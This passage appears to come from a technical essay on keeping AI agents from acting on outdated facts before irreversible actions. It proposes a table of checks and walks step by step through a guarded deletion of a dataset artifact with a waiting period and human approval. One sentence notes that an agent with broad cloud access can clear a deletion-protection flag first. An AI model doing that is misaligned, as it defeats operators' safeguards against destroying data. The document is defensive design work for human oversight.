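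Claude Code's file rules have become looser. Earlier versions refused to edit any file that had changed since the agent read it. According to *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files*, a personal blog post about an older version, the tool checked for changes before showing the approval prompt and again between the approval and the write. Relaxing the rule for edits is reasonable, because an edit still fails if the text it quotes has changed. The change for whole-file overwrites is riskier, because newer models can now replace a file they never read in the session, and an overwrite quotes no old text to check against the file.

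Cloud services' deletion protection is mostly a permission rule. AWS customers can set a flag that blocks deletion of a database, but an agent with broad access can clear the flag first. AWS's waiting period for deleting an encryption key does help with outdated views, because the key stops working at once but isn't deleted for at least a week.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee, override and stop high-risk systems. It also mentions people's tendency to rely too much on a system's output. It doesn't specify how recent the overseer's information must be, and most agents that clean up storage probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

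### Proposed requirements

The table below is a proposal based on this evidence, not an existing standard. It sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and whether the facts they rely on can still change.

| Action | Every premise is a stable fact | Some premise can still change | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| reversible | act on the recorded observation, whatever its age, and save the earlier state | use a version check, or have the runtime reread just before the write | under a second |
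| compensable | confirm each premise once and prepare the repair before acting | have the service test the premises as part of the write; if it can't, the runtime rereads and the operator accepts the remaining risk | milliseconds to seconds |
| irreversible | confirm each premise in the authoritative store, and get approval for the exact action | make the action reversible, or disable the resource and wait; then have the service test the premises, version and approval at commit; if it can't, the agent doesn't act | minutes for approval, up to months for waiting |

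Checks belong first in the service, because only it can test an action's premises at the moment of commit. The runtime supplies the recorded versions and identifiers, and it blocks any irreversible call that lacks them. The human approver decides whether the deletion should happen. The model should still report anything suspicious, but no irreversible action should rely on the model to start a check.

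### The artifact deletion, step by step

Suppose the artifact is the only copy of a dataset and the store keeps no deleted files. Some jobs run quarterly, and cached copies last an hour.

1. **Read.** On 1 March, the agent reads the artifact's record and the reference table in the production store. The runtime records the artifact's permanent identifier, version 17, a count of zero and the time. It takes the intended environment from the task. The deletion is irreversible, and all the premises except the environment can change.
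2. **Disable.** The agent asks the store to block all access and new references. In one transaction, the store locks the record, searches the reference table and tests the other premises and the version. If anything fails, the runtime tells the agent at once which premise was false, and the artifact stays. Otherwise the record moves to version 18. "Nothing refers to this artifact" is now a stable fact, provided that only an operator can lift the block.
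3. **Wait.** The agent waits 95 days, which covers the longest quarter, the cache and a few days for someone to react. It also contacts the artifact's owner. If a job fails, an operator restores access and the task ends.
4. **Approve.** On 4 June, the runtime reads everything again. It shows an engineer the identifier, the environment, the time of the new reading and the fact that nobody can restore the data. The approval covers only the deletion of this artifact at version 18 and expires after an hour. An approval from March would be three months old by now.
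5. **Delete.** The store tests the premises, the version and the approval in the transaction that deletes the artifact. If legal holds are in another system, that system must first reserve its answer. If it can't, the agent leaves the deletion to a person.
6. **Confirm.** The store returns a receipt with the identifier, and only then does the agent record the artifact as deleted. If the reply gets lost, the runtime looks up the identifier before it tries anything again.

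Nearly all the delay comes from the third step. Approval takes perhaps half a minute of reading, plus the time the request waits for the engineer, and the checks at commit take milliseconds. The team also pays for three more months of storage, and the block may cause an outage if a job still needs the data.

If the artifact is instead a compiled program that takes a minute to rebuild, deleting it is compensable, so the agent can skip the wait and the approval and send one delete that includes the premise check.
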